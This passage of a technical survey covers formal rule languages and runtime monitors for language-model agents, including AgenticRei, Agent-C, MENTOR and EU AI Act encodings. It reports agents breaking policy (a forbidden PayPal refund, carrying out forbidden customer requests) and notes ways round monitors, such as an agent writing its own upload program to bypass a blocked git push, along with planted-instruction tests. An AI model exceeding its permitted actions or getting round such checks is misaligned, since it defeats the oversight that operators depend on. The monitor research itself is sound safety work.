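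For the .env rule, the language has to follow data through several steps. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules of this kind in Datalog, a rule language that originated in database research. Adapted to this case, they are:

- Secret(e) ← Reads(e, .env)
- Secret(e) ← DependsOn(e, e′) ∧ Secret(e′)
- Deny(e) ← NetworkSend(e) ∧ Secret(e)

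The second rule can apply to its own results, so it still works if the agent summarises the file, translates the summary and sends the translation. However, Palumbo and colleagues use a DependsOn relation that treats each message from a language model as depending on every message in the history the model received. After the agent has read .env, the rule therefore also blocks harmless messages the agent sends from the same conversation.

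### Which kinds of rule does the AI Act contain?

Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, a paper with Christoph Benzmüller, sorts the Act's language into kinds and proposes a logic for each:

| Kind | Example from the Act | Proposed logic |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition, permission | "shall", "shall not", "may" | standard deontic logic |
| Contrary-to-duty rules | corrective action in Article 20 | dyadic deontic logic, in which a duty can have a condition |
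| Duties of a particular party | providers must have a quality management system | STIT logic |
| Belief | a provider "considers" that a system does not conform | epistemic logic |
| Time | importers must check a system before marketing it | tense logic |
| Exceptions | police may sometimes use biometric identification | non-monotonic logic, which can withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive |
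| Vagueness | "to the extent to which" | fuzzy logic, which gives sentences degrees of truth between 0 and 1 |

No single logic in the table is enough, because one sentence can combine features that need different logics. The duty in Article 20(1) applies to providers, depends on what they believe, follows an apparent breach and requires immediate action. A logic for the whole Act must therefore also specify how the operators interact.

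Under Article 20, a provider that wrongly believes its system does not conform has a duty to act although nobody has broken a rule, so the duty is not strictly contrary-to-duty. A belief operator doesn't cover the whole condition, because a provider that ignores clear test results has reason to believe that its system is faulty, even if it doesn't believe so.

Another problem is that, in Article 36, one party's failure creates a duty for another. "Notified bodies" are organisations that assess whether AI systems conform to the Act. If one no longer meets its requirements, the authority responsible for it must investigate. Lawniczak adds that this failure may not be a violation, since on a strict reading the body only had to meet the requirements before its notification. A translator therefore has to decide how to read the requirements before choosing a logic.

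### Encoding the Act in a proof assistant

Lawniczak also encoded parts of the Act in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. Higher-order logic allows quantifiers over properties as well as objects, so one can define other logics inside it. Lawniczak uses an existing definition of standard deontic logic in terms of possible worlds. Sledgehammer, a tool built into Isabelle/HOL, can then search for proofs of deontic formulas, and Nitpick, another built-in tool, can search for counterexamples and models.

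Lawniczak (2025), in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, the thesis behind the paper, explains the encoding of Article 5 step by step. In simpler notation, the rule on subliminal techniques is:

∀x ((Subliminal(x) ∧ Consequence(x, harm) ∧ Purpose(x, distortion)) → O Prohibited(x))

1. Suppose that a system uses a subliminal technique, causes physical harm and has the purpose of distorting behaviour.
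2. A helper rule states that physical harm is harm.
3. Hence O Prohibited(x): the system ought to be prohibited.

Sledgehammer found this proof. When Lawniczak left out the fact about purpose, Nitpick found a counterexample, as it should.

Duties that arise after a violation could also be encoded consistently, but only in dyadic deontic logic. Sledgehammer derived a contradiction from the encoding in standard deontic logic. With the dyadic encoding, it proved the expected duty, and Nitpick refuted a deliberately absurd duty to "kill everyone".

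Duties of particular agents caused more trouble. Lawniczak encoded a STIT logic with time, but Nitpick could not find a model to confirm that its axioms were consistent. The axioms explain why:

1. Every world has a later world.
2. If v is later than w, and u is later than v, then u is later than w.
3. No world is later than itself.
4. In a finite model, a chain of ever later worlds would have to return to a world it had already passed. By line 2 that world would be later than itself, which line 3 excludes.

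Every model is therefore infinite, but Nitpick looks for finite ones. Lawniczak then tried two extensions of dyadic deontic logic. The first gives each type of agent its own obligation operator. It can express contrary-to-duty rules, but not distinctions within a type. The second takes the agent as an argument, which is more flexible, but it handled contrary-to-duty rules poorly. Nitpick also found no model for it with more than one world, and a single world can't represent both obeying and breaking a rule.

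### Correct proofs from the wrong rules

Successful proofs do not show that the formulas match the Act. Comparing the code with the passages it is meant to represent reveals several differences:

- Article 5(1)(a) applies if distorting behaviour is the objective *or the effect*. The code requires it to be the purpose.
- Article 5(1)(c) prohibits certain kinds of social scoring by anyone. The code covers only systems that public authorities use or have others use for them. The thesis cites the 2021 draft of the Act, which probably explains this condition.
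- Article 20 requires corrective action. The code for it derives a duty to inform the authorities instead.
- The code adds a rule that a provider whose system complies must *not* inform them. Lawniczak included it to fit Chisholm's pattern, and notes that "need not" may be the better reading.

The encoding of an exception has a more serious fault. Article 5 prohibits the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places unless this is strictly necessary for one of several listed objectives. The thesis writes the prohibition so that it applies only to systems that *have* a listed purpose but are not strictly necessary for it. If the police used such a system to identify everyone at a demonstration, which is not among the purposes in the code, the prohibition would not apply. The formula should instead be:

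(Biometric(x) ∧ ¬∃p (Listed(p) ∧ Necessary(x, p))) → O Prohibited(x)

Here Biometric(x) stands for police use of the system in public. The thesis has a second rule for permitted uses, and the two rules conflict if a system has two listed purposes but is strictly necessary for only one. Nitpick still found the encoding consistent, because consistency requires only that the rules have at least one model, and that model need not contain such a system.

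### Vague terms

A translator can treat a vague term such as "appropriate" in three ways. The first is to keep it as a predicate, Appropriate(a, s). The formula is then faithful to the text, but a program can't evaluate it unless someone specifies whether the predicate holds in each case.

The second option is to replace the vague term with a precise condition. A provider might translate "immediately" as "within 24 hours". A program can check that, but it is a new rule, and a court may decide that 24 hours was too slow for a dangerous fault. As with imperfect monitors, the provider can choose a stricter condition to be safe, but this causes more false alarms.

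The third is fuzzy logic, which could assign "this action is appropriate" a degree of truth, such as 0.7. Somebody still has to choose the number, and a monitor that must either allow or refuse an action also needs a cut-off.

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, give an idea of how often this matters. They used language models to extract rules from four documents and label each rule as testable or not. A rule counted as testable if an objective check could decide whether somebody had complied:

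| Document | Rules | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 85.7% |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, selected parts | 117 | 43.6% |
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% |

The order is plausible, since the privacy rule regulates specific acts of disclosure while Articles 8–15 set general requirements for high-risk systems. The exact shares are less reliable, because the testability labels were only 55 percent accurate on 20 passages from the AI Act that human annotators had also labelled.

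### Purpose and content

Two companies can put the same recommendation system into service, one to help customers and the other to manipulate them. Both actions are the same type of event, so a rule about purpose needs information that the action does not contain.

A richer language can at least express the difference. *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context* (Vacura, 2020) proposes a vocabulary with separate parts for events, knowledge and belief, desires and intentions, and obligations. It builds on the calculus by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, which also has an operator for intention. Lawniczak's Purpose(x, distortion) is simpler and only records that a system has a purpose. None of these gives an auditor a way to establish the purpose.

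Rule-writers can sometimes use a recorded event instead. A company could forbid its agent from putting a system into service until a reviewer has approved a written statement of the system's purpose. Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules similarly use the reason the customer gives for cancelling. Such rules are easy to check, but a false statement can satisfy them.

Rules about content cause a related difficulty. Zheng and colleagues quote the instruction "Always explain your reasoning before changes". A monitor can detect that a message came before a change, but checking whether the message explains the reasoning requires interpreting its content.

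Their study shows how common such rules are. They collected instruction files from 64 popular software projects, found 1,361 rules and sorted them by what a program needs in order to check them:

| What the program needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An understanding of meaning or style | 17% | explain your reasoning |
| The contents of a file | 38% | prefer one programming keyword to another |
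| A single event | 29% | never push to the main branch directly |
| Several events or a flow of data | 16% | run the tests before committing |

A language of event types best suits the last two groups, which make up 45 percent of the rules. It can also cover many rules about file contents if "saving a file that contains such a keyword" counts as an event type.

Even a rule about observable actions may not be precise enough to check. Of the 1,127 rules in the last three groups, only 26.4 percent name all the commands, files or patterns they refer to. "The full test suite", for example, means a different command in each project. Among the rules that involve several events, 95 percent need these details from the project or the current task. A pipeline of language models assigned the labels, and human annotators checked a sample of 100 statements. The files come mostly from AI software projects,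 so an airline's or hospital's rule book could look very different.

### Outcomes

Article 5 refers to harm that an AI system "causes or is reasonably likely to cause", regardless of which action leads to it. A rule could make the absence of harm obligatory, but an ought-to-be rule like this would not specify who has to do what. The rule could instead list the harmful event types, but the list would never be complete.

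The rule against pushing to the main branch, which means uploading changes straight to a project's principal version, is a small example of the problem. A monitor can block the usual command, "git push", but the agent could write its own program to upload the changes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such a program would get around rules that match the command, although its network connection would remain visible. Blocking every connection to the server would stop the custom program too, but it would also prevent the agent from downloading code.

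Shi's distinction between ensuring and admitting an outcome does not capture "reasonably likely", which falls between the two and requires a probability estimate and a threshold. Forbidding only AI systems that ensure significant harm would be too weak, because hardly any do, and forbidding every system that admits harm would be too strict, because almost all do.

### Translation by language models

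Translating rules by hand is slow and requires expertise in logic, so researchers have tried to have language models do it. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, present genRTEC, which prompts a model to turn English descriptions into rules for a version of the event calculus that can process streams of events. Among other things, these rules determine when an agent has a permission or a duty.

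They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025, five times each on seven applications. Three were protocols for negotiation, voting and argumentation. The others included monitoring ships and checking whether medical staff follow guidelines. The handwritten reference versions had between 9 and 32 rules. Kouvaras and colleagues compared the generated rules with them in three ways:

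- accuracy, measured by whether both versions gave the same verdicts at the same times on recorded or simulated events
- similarity of the rules themselves, as an estimate of how much correction they need
- the time it takes to evaluate them

For each of the six applications with test data, at least one model had perfect or almost perfect accuracy. Claude was perfect on four, including negotiation and voting, and GPT-5 was perfect on argumentation. But GPT-5 scored much worse on public transport. A company without a reference version of its own rules would not know which model to trust.

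Kouvaras and colleagues describe the main kinds of error without counting how often each occurred:

- *"Or" became "and".* A concession in an argument was supposed to take effect if it was not objectionable or if nobody objected. Claude sometimes required both.
- *Missing rules.* Gemini left out the rule that clears votes before a new round, so old votes could affect the next result. The same error in R2 would leave out the effect of revoking an approval.
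- *Extra arguments.* A duty to send a payment order to a server also named the merchant. The duty applied at the right times, but its name no longer matched the reference, and evaluation became slower.
- *Superfluous rules.* Some rules repeated what others already implied, which did little harm.

The prompts also included much of the interpretation. They listed the available actions, numbered the alternatives and often stated when each condition starts and stops. Article 20 does none of this. The results are therefore good evidence that language models can formalise a clear description, but weaker evidence that they can formalise a law.

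Other studies find a similar gap between form and meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that language models mostly write well-formed formulas, but often not the intended ones. For instance, more than 90 percent of their formulas in linear temporal logic were syntactically valid. Datla and colleagues compared models with human annotators and found that the models were fairly good at finding passages that contain rules, but the contents of the extracted rules scored only 0.24 to 0.30 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

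*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) deals with rules about who may use which data. Of the 31 errors that remained, 18 turned a permission or duty into a statement of what belongs to what. More meaning is lost in the target system, which enforces duties with "must" only as permissions. If R3 went through this system, the agent would be allowed but not required to notify the security officer.

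### Who checks the translation?

Software can check a translation for some faults, such as contradictions and "unreachable" rules, which never apply, without interpreting the text. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports that such static checks found every structural fault the researchers had planted. When language models reviewed sets of 64 rules, they detected an unreachable rule in only 2 or 3 cases out of 10.

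But a set of rules can pass these checks and still misrepresent the law, as the encoding of Article 5 shows. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the rules with the source in two ways. *Coverage* means that each requirement in the text has at least one formal rule, and *faithfulness* means that each formal rule has a basis in the text. A coverage check on Lawniczak's code should reveal the missing corrective action, and a faithfulness check should reveal the condition about public authorities and the added duty not to inform.

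Another method is back-translation, in which a program turns the formal rule back into English for comparison with the original. In the study of access rules, this caught 17 of the 18 errors in which a permission or duty had become a statement of belonging. It also helps with ambiguous rules. If "run the tests before committing" comes back as "run the tests again after every edit", the author can decide whether that was the intention.

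Test cases help most when someone writes them from the original text without seeing the formulas. Lawniczak's test of the biometric rule used a system with a listed purpose, so it could not show that the rule ignores all other purposes. A lawyer who was asked for examples of prohibited uses might well have thought of a demonstration.

A company can ask whoever wrote its own rules what they mean, and can rewrite them if the answer is unclear. Because it can't do this with the AI Act, its translation of Article 20 is only an opinion about what the law requires, and a court may disagree.

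Zheng and colleagues let the agent do part of the translation, since it has read the project and can identify the command that runs the tests. They limit the risk by loading the more important rules before the agent starts and preventing it from weakening them. The rules the agent writes can only add restrictions, but a mistaken or compromised agent might write useless ones. That may be acceptable for a reminder to run the tests, but for R2, the company should have someone other than the agent define what counts as an approval.

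## What happens when such rules are run on agents built on language models?

Putting a rule in a language model's prompt does not ensure that the model follows it. In an example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked an agent to refund an order to a PayPal account. The agent's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to make the refund to PayPal.

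Several research groups have therefore built programs that check each tool call before it takes effect. They differ in what their rules can express, and in what happens after they block a call or when the agent fails to fulfill a duty.

### One call through AgenticRei

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present AgenticRei, whose rules use four deontic notions:

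- A *permission* allows an agent to perform an action.
- A *prohibition* forbids an action.
- An *obligation* requires an action, often because the agent was permitted to do something else.
- A *dispensation* releases an agent from an obligation.

Lokhorst's "waived" means "not obligatory", whereas a dispensation cancels a duty that another rule imposes. For example, a payments agent may have to report a transaction to the authorities unless the other party is exempt.

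One of the examples is almost the same as R3. An agent may install software on a company machine, but must then notify the chief information security officer. Suppose the office agent calls its installer:

1. *Extraction.* A program intercepts the call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource: the agent, installing, and the machine. It also discards any credentials from issuers that the rules do not trust.
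2. *Evaluation.* A reasoning engine outside the language model compares these three items with the rules. It returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". The last applies if no rule permits the call, or if the engine fails or takes too long.
3. *Application.* If the verdict is "permit", the installer runs, and the program adds the duty to notify the officer to the result that the agent receives. Otherwise the installer does not run, and the agent receives a message about the violation.
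4. *Follow-up.* A separate component registers the duty with a deadline and starts an escalation procedure if the agent misses it.

The language model does not influence the verdict, but it decides whether to send the notice, so Joshi and colleagues guarantee that the system issues the duty, not that the agent fulfils it. They leave open what should count as evidence of fulfilment. One proposal is for the officer's system to return a signed receipt, which AgenticRei would store with the duty.

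The formal rules in the examples don't include deadlines. The rule about installing software has no time limit, and in the payments example the words "within 15 days" appear only in a comment for human readers. The 60 minutes in R3 would therefore have to be set in the component that tracks duties.

### Priorities and classes

When two rules conflict, a priority rule can specify which one prevails. In one example, a company prohibits exports of regulated data, but a higher-ranking permission lets agents with a credential from the compliance department export it. R2 could work the same way, with a ban on deleting customer records and a higher-ranking permission for agents with a manager's approval. Because the rules specify who must issue the approval, an agent could not approve its own deletions.

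However, the condition in the export example checks who issued the credential but not which data it covers. If a company used the same condition for R2, an approval for one record would cover all the others, so the condition would also have to name the record.

AgenticRei also reasons about classes. If the company classifies salary letters as personnel files and personnel files as confidential data, a ban on sending confidential data covers salary letters without naming them. If the company later adds another type of personnel file, the ban covers that too.

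The engine works out these relations when it loads the rules, so each decision is a lookup. In preliminary measurements on one machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including less than 1 millisecond for the reasoning. This is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to write a tool call.

Joshi and colleagues support their case with five worked examples and a prototype, but they do not measure whether agents break fewer rules with AgenticRei than without it. The prototype simulates credential checks instead of verifying signatures, and work to connect it to production agents is still under way.

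The payments example shows why such tests would be useful. Its rules are meant to require a treasury officer's approval for high-value payments and a report for those above a legal threshold. But the only permission to make payments requires the officer's approval and does not mention the amount. Under default-deny, the agent would therefore need approval for every payment and would have to report each one unless the other party was exempt.

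### Do Rego and Cedar lack obligations?

Companies already use the languages Rego and Cedar to write access rules for software. Joshi and colleagues claim that neither language has a built-in construct for obligations. They concede that someone writing rules can work around this by adding a separate rule that checks whether an earlier event took place and connecting the rules by hand. For R3, such a rule could refuse every call except the notice while an installation is unreported, much like the earlier rule about ten tool calls.

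The claim is fair about the languages' vocabulary, but they can still be used to express duties. A Rego rule can return structured data as well as a plain yes or no, so an author could make it return "permit" with a list of duties. Another program would then have to track the deadlines, but AgenticRei also uses a separate component for this. AgenticRei's advantage is that "obligation" and "dispensation" have fixed meanings, so the author doesn't have to program how a dispensation cancels an obligation.

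On classes, the paper similarly claims that policy writers using Rego or Cedar must list every type of resource, and that any type they forget is unprotected. But Cedar can test whether a resource belongs to a group, directly or through other groups, which covers some of the same cases. Also, under default-deny, a forgotten type is unprotected only if some broad permission applies to it.

The handling of priorities differs more clearly. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the exception in R2 has to go into the prohibition itself, as in "forbid deletion unless someone has approved it". This is simple for one exception in a company's own rules, but less convenient if several departments write rules independently, because the department that grants an exception may not be able to edit the prohibition.

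### Agent-C and the order of calls

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C for rules about the order of tool calls. Its language has predicates such as "Before" and "After". The trace contains the agent's own calls, so a manager's approval appears there only if the agent looks it up. R2 and R3 could then read:

- Before(delete(r₁), True, f: lookup(r₂), r₁ = r₂ ∧ output(f) = "approved")
- After(install(p₁), True, notify(p₂), p₁ = p₂)

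Here "True" means that the rule applies to every deletion or installation. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic by treating positions in the trace as objects. The rule for R2 becomes:

∀t (tool(t) = delete → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = lookup ∧ record(t′) = record(t) ∧ output(t′) = "approved"))

The weakness of this rule is that a manager may revoke the approval between the lookup and the deletion. Agent-C can avoid this by querying the approvals database at the moment of the deletion. As in the situation calculus, a rule-writer can choose either to search the history or to consult a stored fact.

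Before each call, a solver checks whether at least one continuation of the trace would comply with all the rules. Suppose the agent installs an editor:

1. The agent proposes install(editor). A later notice could still satisfy R3, so Agent-C allows the call.
2. The agent tries to finish without sending a notice. No call can follow the end of the run, so no continuation complies.
3. Agent-C ends the run with an error.

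Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends without such an error complies with the formal rules, but the proof does not imply that the agent will send the notice. R3 also loses its deadline, because positions in the trace count calls rather than minutes.

A failed call can still fulfil a duty expressed with "after", because that predicate cannot refer to the result of the later call. For example, sending a notice would fulfil the duty even if the mail server rejected the message. "Before" can require that the earlier call succeeded, as the condition on output(f) does.

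Agent-C intervenes while the model is producing the call. With open-weight models, whose parameters are public, it can discard a non-compliant call and have the model continue from the point just before it. With commercial models, it must resend the whole prompt. If the model does not produce a compliant call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error message that the model receives at the next step.

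The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. AgentSpec is an earlier rule language for agents. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules:

| Agent | Retail: followed rules | Retail: completed | Airline: followed rules | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
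| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

A system that refuses every non-compliant call should achieve perfect compliance, so the completion figures are more informative. They show that the restrictions did not make the agents less useful. The weakest model gained most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained very little on airline tasks. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow the policies more often without the restrictions.

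Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4 percent of them without Agent-C and in none with it. But the checks take time, and Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, compared with 333 without it.

For rules that require the customer's confirmation, the researchers gave the agent a tool called "action_confirmed", which records the confirmation in the trace. The formal rule checks only that the agent called this tool. As with "confirm_for_deletion" in STAC, the call does not prove that a person agreed.

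### MENTOR and advice after a refusal

Refusing an agent's action can leave its task unfinished. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested a travel agent that should have booked economy class for a customer who asked for business class. AgentSpec refused the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight. Their own system, MENTOR, refuses the booking and proposes the same flight in economy.

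MENTOR's rules about order use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to propositional logic. Let approved(r) and revoked(r) be true when a lookup reports that a manager has approved the deletion of r or revoked the approval. R2 and R3 could then read:

- ¬delete(r) weak-until approved(r)
- always(revoked(r) → (¬delete(r) weak-until approved(r)))
- always(install(p) → eventually notified(p))

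"Weak until" forbids the deletion until the approval arrives, or for the whole run if it never arrives. MENTOR keeps a separate copy of each rule for every record or program, so an approval for one record does not cover another. A second set of rules restricts the arguments of calls, such as the class of a flight.

To decide which calls to refuse, MENTOR treats the run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses their results. It calculates in advance which calls would break a rule or make a breach unavoidable, and which would help to fulfil an open duty. After the office agent installs an editor, R3 works as follows:

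1. The duty to notify the officer is open. The agent may continue with other work, but MENTOR reminds it of the duty after each call.
2. If the agent tries to finish, MENTOR refuses and suggests notify(editor).
3. If the notice fails, notified(editor) is still false, so the duty remains open.
4. Once the notice succeeds, the agent may finish.

This is stricter than Agent-C, under which a failed notice counts and an agent that stops early receives only an error. But in one set of tests, MENTOR let agents finish after 25 tool calls even if duties were still open. Its temporal operators count steps in the run, so they cannot express the 60 minutes in R3.

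MENTOR can give its advice as text or intervene while an open-weight model writes a call. When it intervenes, it blocks words that lead only to unsafe calls and makes words that lead to useful calls more likely.

Anand and colleagues report the probability that an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, which is a more demanding test than average success. The table gives a selection of results for MENTOR with advice as text. MANTRA is a benchmark that the same researchers built, and AgentOrca comes from another group:

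| Tasks | Agent | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANTRA, operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 77% |
| MANTRA, airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% |
| MANTRA, retail | Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% |
| AgentOrca, bank | Qwen3-8B | 37% | 80% |
| AgentOrca, bank | Qwen3.6-27B | 82% | 90% |
| AgentOrca, healthcare | Llama 3.1-8B | 0% | 85% |

The smallest gain, for Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, is within the margin of error. The operations tasks include a case much like R3, in which the agent must check a program and scan it for vulnerabilities before installing it, and archive the scan report before finishing. Success requires the whole sequence of calls to be acceptable, so the scores do not separate how often agents followed the rules from how often they completed the task.

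The verdicts follow mechanically from the rules, but they also depend on work done by language models. Claude Opus 5 translated the manuals into formulas, and another model turns free text into labels, such as "at least 500 km" for the answer to a question about distance. An error in either step can produce a wrong verdict. Anand and colleagues also say that MENTOR does not suit tasks where the agent has to talk to people, so it would not suit an office agent that asks managers for approval in conversation.

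### Combining place, time and content

A monitor can detect some breaches only by combining several kinds of information. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that organises medical evacuations. An aircraft that crosses the front line under a protective medical marking may carry only medical cargo. The agent requests the marking, plans a route, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft across the line. Each of these calls can be acceptable by itself, so to detect a breach the monitor has to know whether the aircraft has the marking, where it is and what the text of the cargo list says.

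A rule in this system can therefore have three parts:

- The *spatial* part concerns where things are and where they could go, including data on a computer network.
- The *temporal* part concerns what has happened before, with time limits. It runs on MonPoly, the program that checked the recorded attacks on AgentDojo.
- The *semantic* part concerns what a text says. In the tests, it was only a list of keywords.

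The spatial part matters for R4. Suppose confidential data must not be able to reach a machine outside the company through any chain of open connections. A first-order formula can describe chains up to a fixed length, so a long formula could list every possible chain in a network with a known maximum size. No single formula covers chains of every length in networks of unlimited size. MonPoly's first-order temporal logic has the same limit, so the monitor calculates separately which machines the data can reach. The Datalog rules for the .env file avoided the problem by letting a rule apply to its own results.

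The monitor tests each proposed call on a copy of its model of the world and refuses the call if the result would break a rule, leaving the original model unchanged. The verdict can be "satisfied" or "violated", with "presumably" added if it rests on the keyword list. The operator can choose whether the monitor refuses presumed violations or passes them to a person.

The monitor's rules can require that an earlier event took place within a certain period, such as a clearance before a launch, but they cannot require the agent to do something later. A company would therefore have to rewrite R3 so that the notice comes before the installation.

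The largest test with an active agent used a scripted planner whose script did not include the rules about sharing casualty records. Without the monitor, the planner delivered the record in all 400 simulated missions but broke a rule in 77.0 percent of them. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85.0 percent. In the other 60 missions, the planner could not reach any permitted facility, so the monitor correctly refused.

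These results come from scenarios that the researchers designed for their own rules, and the evidence on language models is much more limited. They ran a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, 12 times under each condition. When the scenario included a planted harmful instruction, the agent broke a rule in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor still refused an average of 4.6 calls per run when there was no planted instruction.

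The tests also led Kekatos and colleagues to correct their system in two ways that matter for R2 and R4. Every tool that can place a record somewhere now goes through the spatial check. An approval now counts only if it is logged as coming from someone other than the agent.

### Training an agent under a constraint

All these systems check the language model's calls without changing the model. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) instead applies a rule during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state, and its policy is the resulting choice of action for every state. Makarova and Abbas look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a rule, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard".

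The rule is interpreted as an obligation in a STIT logic for agents that act under uncertainty, but the training algorithm uses only the condition on probability, which applies to the policy as a whole. With a threshold of 0.85, a policy can therefore satisfy the condition even if it fails in 15 percent of runs, and no monitor intervenes in those runs.

The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the rule. It then goes through the states one at a time, switching to a more rewarding action if the probability of compliance stays high enough. Makarova and Abbas present a proof that, without random exploration, the final policy satisfies the rule and no permitted change in a single state would improve it.

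However, the proof overlooks policies that return to the same state. The algorithm calculates the probability as if the agent took the new action once and then went back to the old policy. Suppose R3 required only that the officer receive a notice eventually, with probability at least 0.85:

1. While the agent is working, it can send the notice, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. It can also carry on working, which leaves it in the same state. Only the working state earns a reward.
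2. The initial policy sends the notice immediately, so the probability of compliance is 0.9.
3. Carrying on once and *then* sending the notice also gives 0.9, so the algorithm counts "carry on working" as permitted.
4. Carrying on earns more reward, so the algorithm makes it the policy's choice in that state. The agent now works forever and never sends the notice, and the probability of compliance is 0.

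The algorithm could avoid this by recalculating the probability for the whole new policy before accepting a change.

The experiments used two small problems, with four and six states, and no language model. On the first problem, the algorithm found the best permitted policy for both rules tested. On the second, it stopped at a worse policy. Adding random choices helped, but for the harder rule the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. The method also needs the probability of every result of every action, which nobody could list for an office agent that writes e-mails and runs scripts.

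### R1 to R5 in the five systems

None of these papers tests the office agent's rules, so the table below is based on what each language can express. The table omits the second half of R4 because, if R4 bans all exports, all four monitors would refuse them whether or not they are encrypted. A company could instead permit encrypted exports, but none of the four systems lets it rank an encrypted leak as less serious than an unencrypted one, as penalties in AOPL do.

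R5 is difficult for the monitors because they act only when the agent makes a call. They could block the launch of a server if a tool supplied a forecast of the day's bill, but they could not stop a server that was already running.

| Rule | AgenticRei | Agent-C | MENTOR | Multi-aspect monitor | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: may read public documents | express permission under default-deny | allowed because no rule forbids it | allowed because no rule forbids it | allowed because no rule forbids it | no constraint needed |
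| R2: no deletion without approval | yes, if the credential names the record | yes, from the trace or the current state | yes, if a tool reports the approval | yes, and the approval must come from someone else | only as a probability |
| R3: notice within 60 minutes | issues the duty and tracks the deadline outside the rule | requires a notice but no deadline; otherwise the run ends in an error | requires a successful notice but no deadline; refuses to finish, up to a limit | only as a notice before the installation | a notice at some point, with a set probability |
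| R4: no confidential data outside | yes, including subclasses of confidential data | yes, if a tool reports the file's status | yes, if a tool reports the file's status | yes, including chains of connections | only as a probability |
| R5: at most 100 dollars a day | only when the agent makes a call | only when the agent makes a call | only when the agent makes a call | only when the agent makes a call | only if the states record the cost |
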